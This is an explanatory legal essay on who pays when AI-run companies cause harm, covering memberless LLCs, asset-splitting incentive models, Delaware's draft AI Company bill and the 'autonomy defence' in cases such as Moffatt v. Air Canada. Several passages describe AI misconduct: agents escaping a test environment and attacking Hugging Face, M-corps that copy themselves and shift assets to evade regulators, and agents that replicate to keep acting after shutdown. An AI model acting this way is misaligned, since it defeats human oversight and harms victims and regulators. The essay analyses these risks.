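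Bayern has the stronger argument about the definition. The house example is less persuasive, because a judge could leave past sales alone and still order the company to close. A legislature that allowed a gap between members did not obviously intend the gap to be permanent. Bayern answers that dissolution only begins the process of settling a company's affairs, which can take years and which people other than members can carry out.

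Closing this route would also leave others open. Two LLCs can become each other's only member before the founder resigns from both. Or a company can have 1,000 members who barely know one another, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no, which leaves the members unable to interfere. One permissive state would be enough to allow such arrangements, because American states normally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it registered. In Argentina, President Milei would reach a similar result through legislation. Human shareholders were optional in the version he described in June 2026, according to Weeks's *An AI for a CEO?*.

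Bayern emphasises that the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve a company without members, but the law professor Lynn LoPucki wrote that human survival might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Someone with an ordinary claim for damages could seek payment from the company's assets, but if those ran out, there would be no member for a court to pursue. The founder might still be liable for releasing the software carelessly, since resigning from a company does not excuse earlier negligence, but the victim would have to prove that negligence.

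A company without members is nonetheless an odd way to protect an owner's money, because a founder who resigns normally gives up the profits as well as the risk. The danger is greater if someone outside the company keeps receiving the profits, and Bayern envisages beneficiaries who are "functionally and economically shareholders but have no voting power". A court that pierces the corporate veil usually looks for an owner, and these beneficiaries could deny being owners.

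A firm that only wants a shield from liability can more simply remain a member of an ordinary LLC and collect the profits while software runs the business. This does not require any state to accept Bayern's reading of its LLC statute.

### How an entity's assets affect its owner's care

The protection that an ordinary LLC gives its owner depends on how much money the owner leaves inside it. Suppose that the owner cares only about money and can lose nothing except what the entity holds. The owner will then take a precaution only if

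c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(H, K)

where c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of an accident without it and with it, H is the harm an accident would cause, and K is the value of the entity's assets. The expression min(H, K) means the smaller of the two. If the harm exceeds the assets, the owner loses the assets and the victims bear the rest.

The following figures are invented for illustration. A company uses an AI system to control its delivery drones. A serious crash would cause $10 million of harm and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Extra testing would cost $200,000 a year and cut that chance to 1%.

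An owner liable for all the harm would save an average of $400,000 a year from the testing (4% of $10 million), and would therefore pay for it. If the drones belong to an entity holding $1 million, the owner can lose only that amount. The testing then saves the owner an average of only $40,000 a year (4% of $1 million), so the owner skips it. Each year, victims face a 5% chance of $9 million in uncompensated harm, an average loss of $450,000 a year.

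The owner breaks even when 4% of the entity's assets equals $200,000, so the entity needs $5 million. A legislature might therefore require every drone operator to hold slightly more than that. But suppose it sets the requirement at $500,000, with small operators in mind, and the owner divides the fleet among ten entities with $500,000 each. Together they still hold $5 million, but only one entity is liable for any one crash, so the owner saves only 4% of $500,000, or $20,000.

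| Arrangement | Most the owner can lose in one crash | Average yearly saving from testing | Does the owner pay $200,000 for testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner liable for all harm | $10 million | $400,000 | Yes |
| One entity with $1 million | $1 million | $40,000 | No |
| One entity with $5 million | $5 million | $200,000 | Breaks even |
| Ten entities with $500,000 each | $500,000 | $20,000 | No |

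Carlton's taxi companies in *Walkovszky* worked in the same way, with each accident exposing two cabs instead of twenty.

Valaquenta's *Of Equitable Liability* compares limited liability to free insurance against harm above the firm's assets. In the drone example, the entity with $1 million has $9 million of free cover for each crash. If an insurer charged the owner a fair price for it, the premium would be $450,000 a year without the testing and $90,000 with it. Testing would then save the owner $360,000 in premiums on top of the $40,000 it already saves, for the same $400,000 total as under full liability. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the owner has done the testing.

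Real owners behave somewhat differently from what the formula predicts. They may be more careful because they worry about their reputation or about being sued for their own negligence. But they can also take money out of an entity before an accident, which lowers K. Akey and Appel's study of pollution fits the direction of the prediction, although the newly protected companies were far from abandoning care.

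Now suppose all ten entities use the same AI model, and a defect in it causes ten crashes on the same day. The harm is $100 million, but the entities hold only $5 million between them, so victims recover five cents on the dollar. Reducing the chance of this from 5% to 1% a year would cut expected harm by $4 million a year, but it would save an owner of all ten entities only $200,000 a year. If ten different firms owned one entity each, each firm would save $20,000, and perhaps none of them could repair the model.

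### Cheap entities and shared defects

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has modelled both problems in a paper. Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of asset partitioning and limited liability, and asks when this leaves people with good enough reasons to take care, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

The model starts from the fact that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create. An owner can therefore divide a business into many entities with little capital each, which makes a capital requirement on each separate entity ineffective. Zucca finds that the owner keeps most of the protection from liability without dividing the business as finely as possible, since each entity can contain a few units of activity.

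Registering an ordinary company is cheap, and New York's taxi owners ran 150 of them without AI. Running separate companies properly takes more work, because each has its own contracts, accounts and decisions. An AI agent could do much of this work for thousands of companies at once. It could also keep their records and bank accounts separate, so a victim could not point to the sloppy bookkeeping that often helps persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil.

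Zucca also worries that many of these entities would run on the same underlying model. Insurance usually works because accidents happen to different customers at different times. An insurer covering ten drone operators, each with an independent 5% chance of causing $10 million of harm in a year, would pay an average of $5 million a year, and the chance of all ten having an accident in the same year would be about one in ten trillion. If a single defect would cause all ten accidents, the average cost would still be $5 million, but the insurer would face a 5% chance of having to pay $100 million at once. Adding more customers who use the same model makes the possible loss larger without making it easier to predict.

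A shared defect also makes the developer's conduct matter more than any deployer's, because usually only the developer can fix it for everyone. Zucca argues that developers currently bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. That fraction may rise in the EU under the new Product Liability Directive, though not for losses the directive excludes, such as the loss of the architect's drawings.

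In the abstract, Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles many loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The lender, or originator, may then care less about whether borrowers can repay, since other people will bear most of the loss. In this comparison, the developer is the originator and the victims are like investors with the first claim on the money, except that they never agreed to invest and had no chance to price the risk.

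Securitisation rules require originators to keep at least 5% of the risk. Zucca acknowledges that this minimum serves a different purpose but uses it to show how far existing practice is from what AI entities would need. In the drone example, the deployers' $5 million leaves $95 million unpaid after a shared failure. A developer that had to bear 5% of the unpaid amount would lose $4.75 million. Safety work that cut the yearly chance of failure from 5% to 1% would prevent an average of $4 million of harm a year but save that developer only $190,000 a year on average.

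Zucca calculates that efficient care would require the developer to bear nearly all of the loss that deployers cannot pay. If nobody outside the company can observe its safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm its defects cause, because the prospect of paying for failures would be its only incentive. A regulator that can observe the work can reward or penalise it directly.

The model also exposes a weakness in rules meant to keep companies solvent. European insurers must hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving the coming year. In another invented example, a shared defect has a 0.4% yearly chance of causing $100 million of harm. It causes no loss in 99.6% of years, so a similar rule for AI companies could require no capital against it. Testing that reduced the chance to 0.1% would prevent an average of $300,000 of harm a year, but it would not reduce the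 company's capital requirement. Zucca concludes that such rules can give companies almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

These results come from a model of incentives and don't measure how strongly companies respond to them. They are most worrying where many deployers use one developer's AI model for the same task. A single defect poses less risk to a fleet whose operators use different AI models or test their own systems separately. Zucca does not reject limited liability for AI entities but proposes conditions on it, including counting entities under common control together.

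### Companies that can copy themselves

In Zucca's model an owner does the splitting, but in *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) worry about companies in which software could do it. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute. They call companies managed by AI "machine corporations", or M-corps, and regard them as a shortcut to rights that legislators might never grant to an AI system directly.

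Hoel explains in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (2026) that running an American company would give an AI system a short cut to legal rights, because it could use all the rights that companies have won, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel's immediate worry is a proposal in Delaware to let AI agents manage companies. At least four states prohibit AI personhood, but Markovic points out in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026) that those bans would offer little protection, because an M-corp would be an ordinary company with software in charge.

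Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands that do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files several court challenges at once. It moves whatever assets the regulator could reach to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person defeats a computer network's safeguards by operating many false identities, though here each identity is a real company with the right to sue.

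The scenario goes beyond current law, because a decentralised autonomous organisation in the Marshall Islands still needs people to register it and take some part in it. An M-corp group would need looser rules or people willing to lend their names for a fee. Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from selling that service.

Copying would also change the effect of punishment. A manager who considers breaking the law must weigh the expected profit against a fine and possible prison time. No one can imprison an M-corp, so the worst it faces is a fine or dissolution. Hoel and Aguirre conclude that M-corps could break rules whenever it was profitable, and call them "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". The formula for accidents also applies to fines. If an entity holds $500,000, a $10 million fine costs its owner no more than a $500,000 one.

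Prosecutors would also find it harder to prove intent, which many crimes require. In an ordinary company, they look for it in what employees wrote, said and did. An M-corp's nearest equivalent would be the reasoning records of its AI systems, which might amount to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people cannot easily read. If the records were readable, however, their detail could help prosecutors, since few human managers write down every step of their thinking.

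*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) distinguishes human beings, whose fundamental rights no state can revoke, from corporations, which states create and can dissolve at their discretion. An AI-run corporation is therefore easier to stop than an AI system with its own rights would be. Creditors also have a remedy, because courts can often reverse transfers a debtor made to avoid paying.

Dissolving a company and reversing its transfers both work best against a small number of slow opponents. Only the Marshall Islands could dissolve a company it had chartered, although other countries could ban the company from doing business or freeze its accounts. A creditor has to find a transfer before asking a court to reverse it, and by then the money may have moved again. Dissolving a company also does not delete its software. Blycha and colleagues list the risk that an AI agent copies itself onto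 other machines and the copies keep acting after someone shuts down the original or withdraws its authority.

It may even be hard to say which AI system belongs to which company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) opens with a user in 2030 who accepts an offer to speed up a slow internet connection. An AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult another developer's system, while a group of cheap open-source agents examines the user's router. If one of them damaged a neighbour's network, the neighbour would not know whom to sue under a rule that made "the AI" pay. A company with a registered name and a bank account would at least be an identifiable defendant.

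Brakel, Aguirre's colleague at the Future of Life Institute, compares the AI entity, which a firm sets up and then allows to fail, to a foreign subsidiary. The comparison is fair, but it shows that the problem does not depend on AI. People ran the subsidiaries of Cape Industries, and the asbestos claimants still could not recover damages from the parent company.

Even a badly funded subsidiary usually has managers who can refuse a dangerous order, warn a regulator or give evidence about what the parent company told them to do. If the subsidiary were an AI entity, with software making all its decisions, it would have no such managers. A victim would have to build the case from the parent's records, the parent's instructions to the software and whatever the developer had kept.

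## Delaware's proposed company managed by an AI agent

Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, is considering a law for companies managed by software. Its Department of State announced the idea in July 2025 and said it would need legislation (*Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A state committee produced a draft bill for the Delaware General Assembly in June 2026, according to the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026). The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

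No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November, as Quinn reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the committee, told Spotlight Delaware that the General Assembly would not consider it until 2027. The bill would then need a three-fifths majority in each house because it imposes a tax.

One half of the draft sets up a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which the state lifts some of its rules so that businesses can test something new under supervision. The other half defines the AIC and sets out who pays its debts. This second half matters more to an injured person and may outlast the sandbox, because Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has said she wants to move it into the state's permanent law if the test goes well.

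### The company, its manager and its member

The legal person in the Delaware draft is the company. It can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and can carry on any lawful business except banking. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the member chooses. If the company loses its agent, the member has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime.

The draft gives "person" its usual legal meaning but adds that the word, "when used with respect to the manager", includes an AI agent. This gets around the rule that an agent in the legal sense must be a person. The draft also makes the manager "an agent of the AIC", so a landlord who signs a lease with the software has a simpler argument that the company must pay the rent. The AI agent would still not be a full legal person, since it would own nothing and owe no damages.

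Each AIC has exactly one member, who receives its profits. The member may be a human or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company. An AIC cannot be the member of another AIC, and an AIC with no member dissolves. These rules prevent the arrangements Bayern described, in which a founder resigns from a company or two companies own each other.

The sandbox half is narrower because only an entity organised in Delaware may apply to run an AIC, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. A victim who could claim against the party behind the AIC would therefore be claiming against another organisation, usually one whose own owners have limited liability. Applicants must prove they have adequate capital when they apply, but no rule requires the member to keep any particular amount of its own money afterwards.

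### How much money the company must hold

Much of the member's protection depends on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". It must pass five tests:

1. It can continue as a going concern, meaning that it is not about to fail.
2. It has sufficient capital for its businesses.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, such as damages the company may owe if it loses a lawsuit.
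5. Its cash and very short-term securities at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum capital, with no floor or formula and no rule on whether a company that flies drones needs more than one that writes code. These omissions are serious because an owner has little financial reason to prevent harm far larger than the company's assets. An AIC may buy insurance but does not have to, whereas New York's taxi companies had to carry some. The committee running the sandbox could, however, require insurance as a condition of approval.

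The member must supply enough cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC would otherwise fail a test. The member can take profits out only if the AIC still passes all five tests afterwards. The agent can decide on its own to pay out these profits. A member must repay an improper payment only if it knew the payment broke the rules.

### When the member has to pay

Section 81-303 of the draft gives the member ordinary limited liability. Victims may argue that an owner is nonetheless liable because the company was the owner's "instrumentality", or tool, or because it acted as the owner's agent. Under the section, neither argument can succeed on its own if the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harmful act took place.

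John Nay, the chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a simpler rule in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They write that the member is shielded unless it fails to fund the company or uses it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The proposal's text offers victims less than that. If the AIC has too little capital, the member loses its special protection against the two arguments, but the victim still has to prove one of them. A court might be more generous, because the exceptions that follow begin "Even if the AIC is adequately capitalized", which implies that inadequate capital is enough by itself to remove the shield. The drafters could add a sentence to settle which reading is correct.

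The rule is still tougher on owners than the majority was in *Walkovszky*. Judge Keating, dissenting, would have asked whether a taxi company had enough capital when it began business. The draft's test is whether the AIC had enough on the day of the accident, so it also covers an owner who took money out of a company that was once well funded. Under both tests, judges decide afterwards how much was enough.

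An adequately capitalised AIC does not protect a member who "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law". The draft's definition of a wilful violation includes cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The word "used" creates a difficulty for victims, because if the agent broke the law on its own initiative, the member can reply that it used the AIC for a lawful business and that only the agent chose to break the law. The member is also liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, fell outside the purpose stated in the AIC's founding certificate.

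A victim's best way to hold the member liable may be through section 81-302, which preserves liability under other law for the member's own conduct. A member that gave an agent unnecessary access, or ignored warnings about the agent, could be negligent regardless of how much money the AIC held.

The duty to add capital creates a larger problem for the shield. Section 81-402 requires the member to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. A large damages award increases the AIC's liabilities, so the AIC fails the fourth test. Read literally, the duty then requires the member to pay in enough to cover the award and restore the minimum capital, even though limited liability means the member does not owe the award.

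A member would argue that section 81-303 rules out paying the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". It could add that claimants can recover from the member of a dissolved AIC only what the AIC distributed to it after dissolving, a cap that would make little sense if the member had to fund every debt. A creditor would reply that the duty to contribute is a separate, more specific obligation. The member's reading fits the drafters' stated aims better, while the creditor's better fits the wording of the contribution rule. A business could not safely rely on the liability shield until a court or the legislature had decided which reading applies.

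### What the agent knew and intended

Fraud and many other claims depend on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under section 81-103, a court would presume that the agent and the AIC know any fact the agent holds or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily careful person would have foreseen.

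The presumption of knowledge is very wide. No court would presume that a human manager knew everything he could have worked out from his education. A model trained on a large part of the internet can work out a great deal, so an AIC that sold timber treated with a banned preservative could hardly claim not to know about the ban. The AIC could presumably still bring evidence that it did not know. The draft says that everyone except the member is "deemed" to know what the AIC's public filings contain, and this stronger word may leave outsiders no chance to prove otherwise.

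These presumptions help a person suing the AIC. They do not apply to the member or the model's developer, so they make a judgment easier to win without adding to the money available to pay it. They could also help the member, which could cite the statute's presumption that the agent formed the intention.

The proposal may also complicate insurance. Liability policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder intended, and an insurer could argue that the presumption turns a foreseeable accident into intended harm. The drafters could prevent this by confining the presumption to claims that require proof of intent. Insurers that cover directors and officers face a different problem, because an AIC has no human managers to insure. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as arguably "an entirely new challenge" for these insurers.

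### Inside the sandbox

A committee with ten voting members would decide which businesses may form an AIC. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware and the chair of the state's AI commission would sit on it. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would appoint the remaining two members. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court.

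The committee can lift only the state laws, regulations and licensing requirements that an applicant lists, and the agency that enforces a rule can veto its removal. Criminal and consumer protection laws continue to apply, and participants remain liable for civil damages. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that he would not know which exemptions businesses wanted until they applied.

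During the test, an AIC may offer its new service only to counterparties, which the draft defines as entities, so it could not experiment on individual consumers. Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must identify its member and disclose that the test is temporary, that the state does not endorse it, and that a liability shield applies. It must also say where to complain. A business that receives this warning can decline the deal or ask the member for a guarantee.

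People who never deal with the AIC get no warning. An application must describe the risks to them, but approval requires only a plan that protects counterparties if the test fails. The committee could reject an application because it endangers bystanders, but the draft does not require it to consider whether bystanders would receive compensation.

The agent must record every action it takes in a signed log, which could be valuable evidence. Participants must keep their records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. But some people with claims against a dissolved AIC have three years from the published notice of its dissolution to sue. A participant could therefore lawfully destroy the log before the time to sue ran out, unless a lawsuit or another law required keeping it.

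The state must keep most of what it receives confidential, and Quinn notes that the draft exempts many of these records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. A victim could probably still demand the AIC's own copies during a lawsuit, but a journalist or potential customer would find it much harder to learn that an agent had caused similar accidents elsewhere.

The Secretary of State, who administers the sandbox, can suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC to dissolve. The participant must also be able to shut the agent down. Each test can last up to 24 months and the sandbox up to 30 months. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. The legislature reserves the power to change the rules for existing AICs, as Justice Story advised in the *Dartmouth College* case.

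### An accident under the draft

Suppose the freight company whose agent deleted an architect's drawings is a Delaware corporation and forms an AIC to manage its storage. The Secretary of State sets the minimum capital at $250,000, a figure invented for this example. The AIC holds $300,000 in cash and has no debts, and a court accepts that this is enough capital for a storage business. The agent then deletes the drawings, which will cost $400,000 to redo.

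The architect sues the AIC. She still needs a valid claim, but the presumptions help her show that the agent knew whose files they were and meant to delete them. If she wins, the AIC pays her $300,000 and has nothing left.

She then seeks the remaining $100,000 from the freight company. Her negligence claim against the company is weaker than it would have been without the AIC, because the company can reply that the AIC was running the drive. She can still sue the company for its staff's carelessness if they set up the agent's access, but she has much less basis for a claim if the agent arranged the access itself on the AIC's behalf.

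She could also ask the court to enforce the duty to add capital. With a $400,000 debt, the AIC would need more than $650,000 in assets to pass the fourth test again. It has $300,000, so the freight company would have to contribute just over $350,000. The AIC could then pay her in full and still have the minimum capital. The table compares this with other possible outcomes, leaving out legal costs. In its last two rows, the freight company had withdrawn most of the AIC's money before the accident, and the court does not enforce the duty to add capital.

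| Situation | AIC's own money pays | Freight company pays | Architect bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC held $300,000 and the shield holds | $300,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| AIC held $300,000 and the court enforces the duty to add capital | $300,000 | $100,000, plus just over $250,000 to refill the AIC | $0 |
| AIC held $50,000 and she proves it was the freight company's tool | $50,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
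| AIC held $50,000 and she cannot prove it | $50,000 | $0 | $350,000 |

Other provisions could reduce what she receives. The AIC must reimburse its member for most liabilities the member incurs in that role, and the member can claim as a creditor when the AIC closes. Delaware also collects its annual tax of $1,000 before anyone else is paid.

### Several AICs and the model's developer

The draft limits each AIC to one member but does not limit how many AICs a member may have. A business must apply separately for each innovation it wants to test, so the committee could refuse to let an owner divide one fleet among ten companies. No rule requires the committee to refuse, or to add together the capital of companies under common ownership. An owner is unlikely to succeed in splitting a fleet this way while the committee reads every application. If the legislature made the AIC permanent without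 keeping the committee, an owner could form another AIC by filing a certificate and supplying the minimum capital.

The draft never mentions the model's developer as such. The AIC's operating agreement must summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", but a developer that is not the member contributes no capital and has no duty to keep records or repair a defect. The shield covers only the member, so the architect would keep any claims she had against the developer. A developer could set up a subsidiary to act as the member, but the developer would still be liable for its own carelessness in building the model.

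### Supporters and critics

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They point out that software can already run a business, and warn that without an accountable home in the United States, this activity will move offshore, where no court can reach it. Callahan similarly argues that agents already carry out transactions with no clear party accountable when something goes wrong. His example is Morgan Stanley, which he says gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms.

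Morgan Stanley is easy to find and to sue. Victims most need a defined target when nobody can trace an agent's operator, but an untraceable operator has little reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. Every approved AIC would have a registered Delaware entity behind it, which a victim could identify anyway. The better argument for the AIC is that it must hold minimum capital and keep a signed log. Delaware requires neither of an ordinary limited liability company.

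The draft's principal author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that businesses would join the sandbox to test an autonomous entity with a liability shield. He compared it to any limited liability company, which people form so that its owners are "not automatically liable" for its debts. The comparison is accurate, but an ordinary company offers a similar shield with fewer conditions, so the shield gives a business little reason to choose an AIC. An exemption from some inconvenient regulation might attract businesses more.

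Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong or too weak. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers it too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the business law scholar Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would provide the intended protection. The unresolved duty to add capital is a good reason to share her doubt. Baker's criticism would be right if courts ignored that duty and the Secretary of State set a low minimum.

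Delaware has a financial reason to set a low minimum for the company's capital. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new type of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". As Secretary of State, she would set the minimum, chair the committee and administer the sandbox. Norm Ai, Nay's company, leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but a minimum written into the statute, or chosen by an official with no interest in the fees, would protect victims better.

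James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October 2026. According to TechSpot, Comer asked for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Comer is concerned that putting an AI agent in charge could protect owners and investors from liability for the harm it does. This could happen in the architect's case if the shield holds and her loss exceeds the AIC's capital. But if a federal law only banned AICs, the freight company could still put the same agent in charge of an ordinary limited liability company, which has no minimum capital requirement.

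## Saying that the system acted or learned by itself

A company does not need a new legal entity to put distance between itself and an AI system. It can accept that the system has no legal existence of its own and still argue that the system, rather than the company, caused the harm. Spelled out, this autonomy defence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law makes a company pay only for harm that results from its own fault, from a defect in what it sold, or from a wrong by someone it answers for.
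2. The AI system selected the harmful act itself.
3. Nobody at the company ordered the act or could have predicted it.
4. The company therefore does not have to pay.

A company can often prove that its agent selected the act, and sometimes that nobody predicted it. That is not enough to clear the company, because giving an unpredictable system access to other people's property can itself be a fault. The outcome depends largely on how far back a court looks for the company's own decision. In the case of the architect's drawings, the court could look only at the moment of deletion, or also at the day somebody gave the agent permission to delete files.

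Besides denying that it could have foreseen the deletion, the freight company could admit that it was careless about permissions but argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation. Courts do sometimes excuse a careless defendant because of a later event, usually another person's deliberate choice or an extraordinary natural event. A software agent's action is neither, and even a deliberate human choice is not always enough. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a youth detention centre slipped away at night from the officers guarding them and damaged a nearby yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because careless guarding made this sort of damage likely. Nobody doubted that the boys made their own choices, so a developer whose agent escapes from a test environment has a weaker excuse than the Home Office had.

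In a product liability case, the manufacturer would argue that the system had no defect when it was sold and learned the dangerous behaviour afterwards. This version of the defence has had the most support in legislation.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt bought a full-fare ticket that day and, five days later, another for the return flight, then applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

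The airline refused to pay, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed C$880 in a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case is famous for the "separate legal entity" argument, and press reports later attributed the phrase to the airline, but it was the tribunal's. Air Canada's actual argument was broader, because it would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers.

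Rivers answered that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada said the correct policy was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

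The decision is weak evidence of how a well-prepared autonomy defence would fare. The airline, represented by an employee, gave no reasons for its main argument and did not file the contract terms it relied on. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, and his decision does not bind any court.

### How often defendants have used the argument

Defendants have rarely made the argument openly, and none is known to have escaped liability by persuading a court that an AI system was responsible instead. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses the bill that later banned the defence in California, found no example of the defence succeeding and cited *Moffatt* as an attempt. There may have been other attempts, because many disputes settle or end without a published decision.

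The clearest later attempt is a German case from 2026. Two doctors, known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, run a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot allegedly described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued under Germany's unfair competition law. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible whatever data had gone into the chatbot, rejecting the argument that it was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision. The firm suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots say. *Moffatt* fits this reading, since Rivers found carelessness without any evidence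 about how the airline had built or tested its chatbot.

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026) reports in *You can't blame the AI* that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although the connection appeared in none of the cited sources. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, not that the software was to blame. Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability* that the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

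A developer did win a related argument in China. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the court rejected the claim in December 2025, partly because an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot make a binding promise. The news site Sixth Tone adds that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf.

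The Hangzhou developer benefited because the law did not treat its chatbot as a person. But the ruling also rested on the developer's clear warnings, its use of the usual methods of improving accuracy, and Liang's failure to show any actual loss. The Canadian passenger had a much better reason than Liang to rely on the answer, because it came from an airline's chatbot and concerned the airline's own fares. If the Chinese chatbot had misstated the price of its own subscription, the developer would have had a harder case.

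The largest current disputes concern OpenAI. In July 2026, agents running on the company's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

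OpenAI's public reply did not blame the agents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's objection that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. It does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable, because a developer should expect a problem that every major lab knows about. The company may still argue differently in court.

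An autonomy defence might do better against an earlier lawsuit over the same attack. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's allegations that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". Here the plaintiff describes software as knowing something. The allegation about the staff matters more, because OpenAI could reply that no one there knew what the agents were doing. That reply would be a much weaker answer to a charge of carelessness. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, similarly notes that consumer protection liability covers the acts of autonomous agents, while criminal hacking laws may not reach as far.

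### The responsibility gap

Many arguments that nobody is responsible for an AI system's acts go back to a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. Traditionally, he wrote, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does because they can control it. But a learning machine changes its behaviour after it leaves the manufacturer. Matthias concluded that the manufacturer "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour" (quoted in Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026) and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. The machine cannot be responsible either, so society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

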